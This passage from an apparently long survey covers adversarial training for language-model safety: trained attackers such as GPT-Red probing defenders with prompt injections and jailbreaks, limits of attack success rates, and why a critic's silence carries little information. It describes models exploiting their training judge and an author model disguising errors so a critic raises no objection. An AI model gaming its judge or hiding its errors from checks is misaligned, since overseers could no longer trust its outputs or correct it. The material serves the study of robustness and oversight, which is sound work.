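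These results don't show whether a zero-sum reward is worse, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge grade single answers and kept everything else the same, the HarmBench rate rose from 4.7 to 14.1 percent and the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5 to 30.8 percent. When they stopped using a slowly moving average of each model to generate the training conversations, the WildJailbreak rate rose to 49.5 percent. The closest to a direct comparison is a version of AdvGame that used graded answers and a training algorithm similar to Self-RedTeam's, but kept the swapped rewards and separate models. It scored 14.9 percent on HarmBench and 22.3 percent on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8 and 41.1 percent for Self-RedTeam. Swapped rewards and separate models therefore probably help, but the judge and the averaging account for at least as much of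 the improvement.

The run with graded answers also produced misleading training scores. Both attacker and defender seemed to do better than in the main run according to the run's own judge, but independent tests showed that the defender was less safe and less useful. This suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

Training the attacker made little difference on HarmBench, where the defender scored 5.1 percent with an attacker that learned only to write in the right format and 4.7 percent with a trained attacker. The difference was larger on WildJailbreak (16.6 and 8.5 percent) and DAN (15.0 and 10.3 percent).

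Their analysis also suggests that the choice of attacker reward matters less in principle than in practice. The defender sees the prompt before it answers, so each prompt has a best answer regardless of who wrote the prompt. An ideal defender is therefore the same under any attacker reward, whether zero-sum, swapped or something else. In practice, the attacker's reward matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on, and a short training run covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

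### Training for safety with a partner

Safety training can also do without an opponent. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to cooperate, using a method called WaltzRL. A conversation agent answers the user. A feedback agent then decides whether the answer is unsafe or needlessly refuses, and if so writes advice that the conversation agent uses to revise it. The conversation agent receives a reward of 1 for an answer that is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent receives the change in that reward, so it gets 1 for advice that repairs a bad answer and −1 for advice that spoils a good one. It receives this reward only when it has also labelled the original answer correctly.

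This method uses prompts from existing collections of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that models often refuse, instead of training an attacker. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded against each system, and the percentage of harmless requests that each system refused in a second test, OR-Bench.

| System | Successful attacks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
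| Original model | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| Original model with a filter that blocks unsafe answers | 16.0 | 48.7 |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Two untrained copies working together | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| One untrained model given the correct verdict on its answer | 10.6 | 28.2 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 9.9 |

The filter made the model safer but less useful. WaltzRL improved on both measures, and its users get both agents, whereas Self-RedTeam's users get only the defender's side of the training. However, ordinary reinforcement learning on a single model achieved much of the gain without an opponent or a partner. The fifth row shows that truthfully telling a model its refusal was unnecessary often didn't change its response, while WaltzRL's detailed advice worked better.

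Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both agents to succeed. Their tests used attacks written in advance, so they don't show how the pair would do against an attacker that could adapt to both. The cooperative method lacks an opponent that searches for new weaknesses, and the two approaches could be combined.

### Why attackers narrow

A trained attacker is useful only while it keeps finding different weaknesses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft alternated between training attackers and training separate defenders. For harmful goals, a judge scored how fully the defender's answer met the goal. The attacker earned that score, *A*, and the defender earned 1 − *A*, so those two rewards were constant-sum. The attacker also earned a score for the quality of its prompts. The defender earned a score for being helpful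 on harmless requests, which did not come from the attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, trained only against GPT-4.1, succeeded on about 90 percent of test goals against that model and on 82 to 93 percent against three other models. Over training, however, it settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests. Training a Qwen defender against such an attacker cut the success rate of WildGuardTest attacks from 23.7 to 1.7 percent. The success rate of DAN attacks, which looked unlike the attacker's, fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the defender improved less on DAN because the attacker's framings were so narrow.

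They tried two remedies that encourage a model to keep its wording varied. One made the attacks slightly more diverse but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied, but the main strategy stayed the same. The same attack can be worded in many ways, so varied wording does not imply varied strategy. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a pool of defenders.

The attacker's initial strength also mattered. When both models began untrained, the defender soon dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Training the attacker alone first lowered the average WildJailbreak rate from 32.1 to 21.8 percent, although results varied widely between runs. Using an attacker with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion also produced a safer defender. The KataGo adversary needed a similar head start before it could learn anything from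 a strong opponent.

### GPT-Red and a crowd of defenders

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the browsing agent in its Atlas browser (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025), then built a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the model took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models, making this the largest published training run devoted to safety.

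Most of GPT-Red's training environments are ordinary tasks, such as browsing, handling email or writing code, that OpenAI had already built to train its models. The program pauses the defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red change one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of a web page. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The program rejects invalid attacks, such as those that alter something no outsider could reach, and gives GPT-Red no reward for them. If the attack is valid, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place.

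The rewards are usually asymmetric. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal, while the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. If the defender resists the attack but fails the task, neither model earns a reward. Under a strictly zero-sum rule, GPT-Red would gain whenever the defender failed, so it could earn a reward just by disrupting the defender's work. The rewards are often symmetric for direct injections, where a program can check whether the defender broke a rule. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red tries to raise a harmfulness score that the defender tries to lower. OpenAI therefore uses opposed rewards where failure is easy to define, and separate rewards where the defender also has a task to finish.

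In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies. Training only the attacker against one frozen defender made it better against that defender, worse against others, and more likely to repeat itself. Wallace and colleagues fixed this by training the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. An attack that defeats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker does better by probing each for its own weaknesses. They took attacks that an early GPT-Red had found against each of nine frozen defenders and tried them on the other eight, and many failed. AlphaStar's league similarly kept a varied population so that no single strategy would be enough.

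A smaller experiment on direct injections used cross-play to check for cycling. Later checkpoints of the attacker did better against nearly all checkpoints of the defender, so the attacker was not merely replacing old attacks with new ones. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose almost steadily, and it ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could refine its attacks by querying the defender. These results suggest real optimization pressure, but they do not show that the defender is hard to exploit, because the defenders in the KataGo arms race passed the same kind of check and still lost to newly trained attackers.

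GPT-Red also outperformed people on scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the model found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. Part of this difference arose because GPT-Red could test its drafts on the defender many times. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers with a single attempt and did much better when it could query the defender. They add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

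### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, whose largest version is called Sol. The most useful results come from tests that differ from the training in a known way. For some of these tests, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits and runs software on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, adds tests on stored injections.

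| Test of GPT-5.6 | How it differs from the training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections written by GPT-Red | New environments, same attacker | 0.05% succeed against Sol |
| GPT-Red attacking the competition scenarios | New scenarios, same attacker | Under 4% succeed |
| Attacks by people in the competition | Human attackers, stored attacks | None succeed |
| Stored injections in search and in calls to other programs | Strengthened versions of known attacks | 9% succeed against Sol |
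| Strongest GPT-Red attacks, unused datasets and agentic coding | Harder attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Model resists more than 50%, and up to 89% |

The failure rate ranges from zero to nearly half, depending on the test. Some of the failures in the last row may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues note that noisy labels prevent any model from reaching 100 percent on some tests. Most of the variation probably comes from how hard and unfamiliar the attacks are.

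GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent of attacks in one class of direct injections that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. Sol resisted 91.0 percent of the stored injections in search and program calls, compared with 69.7 percent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI also tested for needless refusals and loss of general ability and found neither, so neither explains the model's robustness.

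The gains did not extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports in the system card that Sol resisted sophisticated jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. This is unsurprising, because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, and on attacks spread over several turns, than on prompt injections. In production, OpenAI adds classifiers that watch for and block harmful answers. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without adjustment. The best one succeeded on 10 percent of tasks in a cybersecurity test during the first campaign, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

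The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had more help than real attackers would get, including access to the safety monitor's reasoning and immediate reports of the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expects that more testing would find similar ones.

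OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, it reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer tasks. The company checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are stronger evidence than the first check, which only confirms repairs, because an attacker that has improved since the last model can find weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired. OpenAI also put more work into the model's own resistance, after concentrating on the surrounding safeguards for GPT-5.6.

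### What a low attack success rate lets an overseer conclude

An attack success rate depends on the defender, the attacker, the number of tries, the tasks and the judge. Three of the papers in this section measured the same untrained model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on WildJailbreak, but used different judges and settings. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 39.0 percent, Paulus and colleagues 58.6 percent, and the Self-RedTeam researchers 67.5 percent. A defender with a 30 percent rate in one paper may therefore be weaker than one with a 40 percent rate in another, and rates can only be usefully compared when they are measured under the same conditions.

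Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defenders with AdvGame using scores from different judges. They scored their own defenders with each benchmark's recommended classifier, but took AdvGame's results from Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o. Their untrained Qwen model scored 18.8 percent on HarmBench, while Paulus and colleagues had measured 31.6 percent. Both methods scored 4.7 percent after training, but because the judges differed, this is not evidence that they are equally good.

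The number of tries matters just as much. If each attempt had an independent 0.05 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Successful attacks may be concentrated in a few environments, which would protect users elsewhere, but an attacker who learns from each failed attempt does better than one who guesses. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that refined its attack by querying the defender succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate tries. An overseer deciding whether to let a model handle private email needs to know how likely a determined attacker is to succeed eventually, which the average success rate per attempt does not show.

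The test also needs an attacker that the defender has not trained against. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on its attacks. Testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red is a little like testing the repaired KataGo with the adversary that prompted the repair. That adversary looked harmless until it was trained further. GPT-Red is a harder test than a fixed adversary because it can adapt during each test by querying the defender. A still harder test would be to continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and report how much compute it needed before it began to succeed.

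If the test conditions are the same, a lower attack success rate shows that the newer model resists those attacks better. If the model also still answers harmless requests and finishes its tasks, the overseer can conclude that the training worked as optimization pressure. The model may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack, as GPT-5.6's unchanged resistance to jailbreaks illustrates, and any particular answer it gives may be wrong.

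Successful attacks are more informative than failed ones. An overseer can rerun a successful attack, see what the model did, and decide whether it matters, without relying on the judge used for scoring in training. A failed attack may mean that the defender is strong, but it may also mean that the attacker was weak, had narrowed to a few strategies, or ran out of tries.

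## Why an optimal critic carries no information at equilibrium

When an attack fails, an overseer can't tell whether the defender is strong or the attacker is weak. A critic that finds no fault raises the same doubt, and training a model against that critic makes it worse. GANs are the clearest example. When training succeeds and the generator matches the real data, the optimal discriminator scores every image 1/2, so its score can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones.

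### How much a discriminator can report

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and shows the overseer a real image if it lands heads and a generated one if it lands tails. Before looking, the overseer's uncertainty about the source is one bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. After seeing an image *x*, the probability that it is real is *D\*(x)*, the best discriminator's score, and the uncertainty that remains is

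*h(D\*)* = −*D\** log₂ *D\** − (1 − *D\**) log₂(1 − *D\**).

After seeing an image, the remaining uncertainty about its source is *h(D\*(x))*, which is one bit when the score is 1/2 and zero when the score is 0 or 1. The mutual information *I* between the image and its source is the average amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the source, or 1 minus the average of *h(D\*(x))*. As *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (2021) explains, *I* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Its maximum is 1 in bits, or log 2 in nats.

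With logarithms to base 2, the GAN's payoff against the best discriminator is −2 times the average remaining uncertainty, so

*V(D\*, G)* = 2*I* − 2.

The generator minimizes this payoff, which it can do only by lowering *I*. Training therefore rewards the generator for removing the information about the source that the discriminator could use. A larger discriminator doesn't change this, because nothing computed from an image can carry more information about the source than the image does.

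The arithmetic is easier to follow with coins in place of images. Let the real data be flips of a fair coin, and let the generator be a biased coin that imitates it. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives the divergence as

*I* = *H(M)* − ½(*H(P)* + *H(Q)*),

where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of a distribution, *P* and *Q* are the two coins, and *M* is an even mixture of them. If the imitation lands heads 90 percent of the time, the mixture lands heads 70 percent of the time and has an entropy of 0.8813. The fair coin's entropy is 1 and the biased coin's is 0.4690, which average 0.7345. The difference is 0.147 bits.

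| Imitation's chance of heads | Best critic's score for heads | Best critic's score for tails | Best critic's accuracy | Information per flip (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 70% | 0.147 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |

The accuracies follow from a result in *The Minimax Principle II*. The best discriminator's advantage, meaning how much more often it classifies real samples as real than generated ones, equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. For the 90/10 coin this distance is 0.4, so the accuracy is 1/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.7.

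The information falls much faster than the bias. The 60/40 coin is a quarter as biased as the 90/10 coin, but each flip provides only about a twentieth as much information. These small amounts add up if the overseer can see many flips from the same source, unless the imitation is perfect and each flip provides no information. With 1,000 flips of either a fair coin or the 60/40 coin, an overseer who answers "imitation" whenever there are more than 550 heads will be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

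For someone who only wants realistic images, training has succeeded when the best discriminator can't tell real images from generated ones. An overseer usually needs to know something else, such as whether a particular answer is correct. In adversarial distillation, for example, once a student model gives each answer as often as its teacher does, the best critic gives right and wrong answers the same score. The student also stops learning from the critic, because the algorithm Ma and colleagues use subtracts the average score for each prompt, which leaves zero when all the scores are equal.

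### A critic that checks work

Suppose an author model writes 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. A critic objects to 18 of the wrong answers and to none of the right ones, so only 2 of the 82 answers it accepts are wrong. An overseer gains a lot from this critic, because its verdict removes 0.59 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

The developer then trains the author until the critic never objects. The author can reach that point by correcting the 18 errors or by changing them into errors the critic misses.

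| | Wrong answers | Objections | Wrong answers among those without an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 18 | 2 of 82 |
| After training, errors corrected | 2 | 0 | 2 of 100 |
| After training, errors disguised | 20 | 0 | 20 of 100 |

The critic raises no objections whether the author has corrected the errors or disguised them, so the overseer can't tell which happened. The training records don't help, since objections fall from 18 to 0 in both cases. The author may also correct some errors and disguise others, leaving anywhere from 2 to 20. The outcome depends on which the author finds easier, since the reward is the same for both. A critic that always objects is no more useful, because its response is also the same in every case.

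Image generators have learned to do something close to disguising their errors from the particular discriminator they train against. In *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019) trained a generator against discriminators of different sizes on small photographs. Alongside each discriminator they trained an auxiliary one with the same design and data but different initial random weights, which sent no gradients to the generator. When the original discriminator was small, the generator could bring its loss on that discriminator to zero while its images got no closer to the real ones, as measured by the auxiliary discriminator.

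Freezing the critic makes this easier. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) froze the discriminator of their BigGAN model, and the generator collapsed and pushed the discriminator's loss above 300. A frozen discriminator's scores for real images don't change, so the high loss must have come from scoring the collapsed images as strongly real. The language-model student whose answers grew to 1,300 tokens was also exploiting a frozen critic.

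The argument holds only if the author can satisfy the critic completely. If the author can neither correct nor disguise 5 of the 18 errors, the critic keeps objecting to those 5, and each objection is as informative as before. Real training often stops well short of the optimum, because the author is too small, the run is too short, or the two models cycle. The meaning of the critic's silence also depends on its strength. If the critic could catch all 20 errors, the author could not disguise any of them, and silence after training would mean that every answer was right. The overseer has to learn the critic's strength from some other source, because a weak critic would also be silent after training.

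### Using the verdict before equilibrium

Real GANs stop short of equilibrium, so a trained discriminator still has information that the generator lacks. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) suggest that the generator hasn't learned this information during training because both networks have limited capacity, modelling a distribution may be harder than detecting that a model of it is wrong, and developers may stop training too early.

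Their method filters the generator's output using the ratio *p_data*/*p_g*, which measures how much more common an image is among real images than among generated ones. The discriminator's odds give this ratio. The filter keeps each generated image with probability equal to its ratio divided by *M*, the largest value of the ratio.

With the 90/10 coin, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for heads and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for tails, so the filter keeps every tail and one head in nine. Out of 100 flips, it keeps 10 heads and 10 tails on average, matching the even split of a fair coin, and discards the other 80. With the 60/40 coin, it discards only 20. When the imitation is perfect, both ratios are 1, so the critic adds no information and the filter keeps every flip.

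For images, the ideal filter would reject almost everything, and it needs a discriminator that nobody can train exactly. Azadi and colleagues shifted the acceptance rule to let a usable share of samples through, because 98.9 percent of them had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted without the change. On a test with 25 clusters of points, filtering raised the share of good samples from 70 to 90 percent, and the filtered samples covered just as many clusters. On ImageNet photographs, it raised the Inception Score of their best GAN from 62.36 to 76.08. This score is higher when a classifier can confidently assign each image to a class and the images cover many classes. The FID improved from 14.79 to 13.57 according to the paper's results table, or to 13.75 according to its abstract.

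*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists half a dozen later methods that build on this idea. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses the discriminator's gradient to improve the generated images instead of discarding the bad ones.

According to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), the same ratio, estimated by a classifier, can reveal regions of the data that a generator models badly, provided that the classifier is large enough and well trained. The paper also gives a way to check the classifier, which is to weight each generated sample by its ratio and see whether the weighted samples reproduce the real data one variable at a time. The coin's ratios pass this check, since 0.9 × 0.56 and 0.1 × 5 are both about 0.5. If a classifier fails it, its ratios are not reliable evidence about the generator.

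### Critics that are at chance because they are weak

A discriminator's chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that the generator is good. Brock and colleagues tested BigGAN's discriminator on ImageNet photographs before training had collapsed. It classified more than 98 percent of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55 percent of validation photographs, which it had never seen. They concluded that it had memorized the training set. This didn't trouble them, because they thought its job was to "distill the training data and provide a useful learning signal" for the generator.

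The first figure shows that BigGAN had not reached equilibrium, though the second alone might suggest it had. At equilibrium, the discriminator would score every image 1/2, including the ones it trained on. The near-even split on new photographs is still odd. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, a forum post, points out that a discriminator that accepted only memorized images would reject nearly all new ones. The post's tentative explanation is that the network behaves nonsensically on images unlike those it trained on.

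Adlam and colleagues saw the same thing in smaller GANs. On test images, the original discriminator's estimate of the distance between real and generated images stayed near zero, as a random network's would. The generator still learned from it, and learned better when the discriminator was larger, a result the researchers found puzzling. A critic can therefore help train a generator even when its scores on new images are worthless to an overseer.

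A critic can even do worse than chance. Ma and colleagues measured how often their critic preferred the teacher's answer to the student's newest one. When the critic trained only on the newest student answers, its accuracy fell below 50 percent six times during training. When half of each batch came from earlier student answers, this happened once. An optimal critic never falls below chance, because it could always guess, so these dips show that the critic had not kept up with changes in the student's answers.

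A model can learn from a critic that gives it no information. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent learns to copy an expert's behaviour, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's. The agent's reward is a function of the discriminator's score. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) fixed that score at 1/2, so the agent received no information about the expert. The agent still learned to complete the task in the simpler of their grid worlds.

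The sign of the reward explains this. One common reward, log *D*, is about −0.69 per step when *D* is 1/2. The agent loses reward at every step, so it learns to end the episode quickly, and in those worlds it could only do so by reaching the goal. Its progress is therefore weak evidence that the critic provides any information. In worlds with other ways to end an episode, such as touching lava or opening the wrong door, agents rewarded by log *D* learned poor strategies even when the discriminator was learning normally. Another common reward, −log(1 − *D*), is about +0.69 per step when *D* is 1/2, so the agent learns to wander. Jena and colleagues recommend log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is zero when *D* is 1/2.

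### What can survive inside the critic

If GAIL's agent matches the expert perfectly, its discriminator outputs 1/2 for every action in every situation. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this constant output makes the discriminator unusable as a reward for training another agent. The discriminator in their own method, AIRL, ends with the same output but contains a learned reward function.

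The method gives the discriminator a fixed form. For an action *a* in a state *s*,

*D(s, a)* = e^(*f(s, a)*) / (e^(*f(s, a)*) + *π(a|s)*),

where *π(a|s)* is the agent's own probability of choosing that action, which the program knows and inserts, and *f* is the only part that learns. When the agent matches the expert, *D* is 1/2 everywhere. The two terms in the denominator must then be equal, so *f* is the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing the action. Fu and colleagues show that this is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the expert's overall prospects in that state.

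If the expert goes left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent of the time in some state, the agent does the same at equilibrium. The discriminator's output is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) for left and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) for right. Both equal 1/2, so the output doesn't distinguish the two actions, but *f* is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, which still shows how strongly the expert prefers left. GAIL's discriminator has no fixed structure, so it has no comparable term at the optimum.

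This answers the information argument less well than it seems to, because at equilibrium *f* is also the logarithm of the agent's own probabilities, so anyone who can query the agent already has the same numbers. The advantage function is also tied to the environment the agent trained in. In small random environments, Fu and colleagues found that an agent trained on this reward did only slightly better than random behaviour once the environment's dynamics changed.

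Fu and colleagues then split *f* into a reward that depends only on the state and a second term that absorbs the effects of the environment. If the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected, this recovers the true reward up to a constant. The recovered reward is more useful than the agent's probabilities because it can train a new agent for a changed situation. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new agent trained on the recovered reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, with an average score of 130.3. The agent that GAIL had trained on the intact robot made no progress on the disabled one and scored −58.8. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, well above the agent trained on the recovered reward.

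The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and training may not reach it. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) compared imitation methods on four simulated robots, with the same tuning budget for each method. AIRL scored below the demonstrations on all four. On one robot, AIRL averaged 24 and GAIL averaged −863, while the demonstrations averaged 787. They mainly recommend considering methods without an opponent.

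AIRL's inner term still carries information at equilibrium because the critic's formula includes the policy's probability of each action, which is known exactly. A critic that only objects or stays silent has no such term, and nobody has an exact formula for the probability that an answer is wrong.

### Testing with a fresh critic

The information that training removes from a critic's scores may still be present in the generator's samples. An overseer can look for it by freezing the generator and training a new critic. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) calls this an independent critic. It trains on held-out validation data, never sends gradients to the generator, and can reveal that the generator has overfitted its training images. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) recommends comparing generated samples with both the training set and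 a test set. The samples should be about equally close to both if the generator has learned the distribution, but closer to the training set if it has memorized that set.

Adlam and colleagues trained independent discriminators against their finished generators. The new discriminators' estimates generalized well to test images and tracked the FID, but those of the original discriminators did not track image quality.

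Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*. They trained new classifiers from scratch to separate real photographs from the output of finished generators, then asked how much detail they had to remove before the classifiers failed. For faces, they used 70,000 real images and 70,000 from each of three generators: the GAN StyleGAN2, a latent diffusion model, and VD VAE, a variational autoencoder, also trained without an opponent. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy, in percent, on images it had not trained on.

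| What the classifier received | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Faces shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels | 86.2 | 91.9 | 73.7 |
| Faces shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | 58.4 | 69.3 | 58.1 |
| Only the positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

People struggle to tell faces generated by StyleGAN2 from photographs, yet a newly trained classifier is almost never wrong. Even at 16 × 16 pixels, its accuracy is 86.2 percent, which means its output carries at least 0.42 bits of information about whether an image is real, out of a possible 1. The StyleGAN2 generator is therefore far from the equilibrium at which an unlimited discriminator would output 1/2, whatever its own discriminator output at the end of training. Rafi and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits and with text-to-image models, including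 Midjourney.

A fresh critic that finds a difference is strong evidence that the two distributions differ, but one that finds none is much weaker evidence that they match. Rafi and colleagues give two reasons. Another classifier might have succeeded, so they trained several designs and checked that these could detect tiny changes to images, such as a barely visible blur. And if a generator produced near-copies of real images, no classifier could separate the two sets, even though the copies would not be new samples from the distribution. The bounded-discriminator theorem gives a third reason, because a generator that draws from a long enough list of images can fool every critic of a given size.

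A new critic may also favor the same outputs as the old one. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020), a newly trained convolutional network rated a GAN above two generators trained by other methods. The paper suggests this may simply be because the GAN's training objective resembled the test.

This matters most for the critic that checks answers. If the author has disguised its errors, a new critic built and trained like the old one will probably miss them too. The overseer needs a check that fails in different ways, such as people working through the answers by hand. Even a small check can help. If an expert examines 20 of the 100 answers, chosen at random, the chance of finding no errors is 64 percent if the author corrected its mistakes and left 2, but only 0.7 percent if it disguised them and left 20. Finding no errors is therefore nearly 100 times as likely in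 the first case, whereas the critic was equally likely to report none in both.

A fresh check stays useful only if developers do not train against it. If they reward the author for passing the expert's inspections, the author will eventually learn to satisfy those too, and the overseer will need another check.

### A verified equilibrium is evidence about the process

Even when the critic's verdict is uninformative, an overseer can still draw conclusions if there is good reason to believe that the game reached equilibrium. For example, if someone could prove that a GAN had reached equilibrium against an unlimited discriminator, we would know, without looking at any scores, that the generated images had exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

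At equilibrium, the generator's output as a whole matches the real data, including its flaws. If 3 percent of the real photographs are blurred, 3 percent of the generated ones will be too, and the discriminator will give blurred and sharp images the same score. Likewise, a student model that exactly matches its teacher is wrong as often as the teacher, on the same kinds of question, and the critic's scores can't identify the wrong answers.

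In the example with the 100 answers, verifying the equilibrium shows only that the author has left nothing for the critic to object to. The overseer also needs to know which errors the critic could catch and whether the author corrected or disguised them. With evidence that the author corrected them, the overseer could estimate the error rate at 2 percent and decide whether that is acceptable for the job. That estimate would be the same for every answer, so finding the two wrong ones would take another check.

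## Stable equilibria in which a checker learns nothing from the party it checks

A critic that can only object or stay silent may stop being useful to an overseer once training succeeds. Other methods rely on a party that says more, such as a model that explains why its answer is right. How much a checker can learn from an explanation depends on which parties training sets against each other. In a GAN, the overseer is outside the game and reads the discriminator's score. A model that explains its own answer is addressing the party that will judge it, so that party's decision affects its reward.

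### An informant wholly opposed to its listener

Suppose an informant sees how a coin has landed and sends a message to a listener, who then guesses. The informant pays the listener a penny for a right guess and collects a penny for a wrong one. Without the message, the value of this game is zero. The message doesn't change that, and the proof takes two lines:

- The listener can ignore the message, so the value to the listener is at least what it was without one.
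- The informant can send random noise, so the value to the listener is at most what it was without one.

The same argument applies to any two-player zero-sum game in which one player can send the other a free message, however much the sender knows.

The listener can still learn from an informant that plays badly. If the informant lies 60 percent of the time, the listener should believe the opposite of every message, and will be right 60 percent of the time. An informant that always lies is as informative as one that never lies. To reveal nothing, the informant has to make its messages unrelated to the coin.

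Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, defines it as a message that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff to send, doesn't bind the sender, and can't be verified by the listener. Wolitzky's MIT course notes (*Lecture 4*, 2024) explain that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to what the sender knows and the listener acts as if it had heard nothing. In a zero-sum game, every other equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. This holds only when the payoffs are exactly opposed. A message may still help if the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders but care about the differences to different degrees.

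### What an opponent's behaviour reveals

An opponent's actions can mislead an overseer too, even if the opponent isn't trying to communicate. Suppose an attacker chooses between two sites, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, and a single guard can cover only one. An attack gains the site's full worth if the site is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

If the guard covers the valuable site with probability *p*, an attack there gains 3(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the lesser site gains *p*. The guard does best by making the two gains equal, which gives *p* = 3/4. If the attacker chooses the valuable site with probability *q*, the guard loses 1 − *q* on average by covering the valuable site and 3*q* by covering the other. The attacker does best by making the two losses equal, which gives *q* = 1/4. The table shows what the overseer can expect to see over 400 attacks.

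| | Valuable site | Lesser site |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | 3 | 1 |
| Time guarded | 75% | 25% |
| Attacks | 100 | 300 |
| Successful attacks | 25 | 225 |
| Total loss | 75 | 225 |

The valuable site attracts few attacks because the guard is usually there, so an overseer who counts attacks, successes or total losses would wrongly conclude that the lesser site is the main weakness. If the guard moved to the lesser site for good, the attacker would switch to the valuable site and gain 3 every time, four times the current average of 0.75. In general, with sites worth *a* and *b*, the attacker chooses the site worth *a* with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), so the more a site is worth, the less often the attacker goes there.

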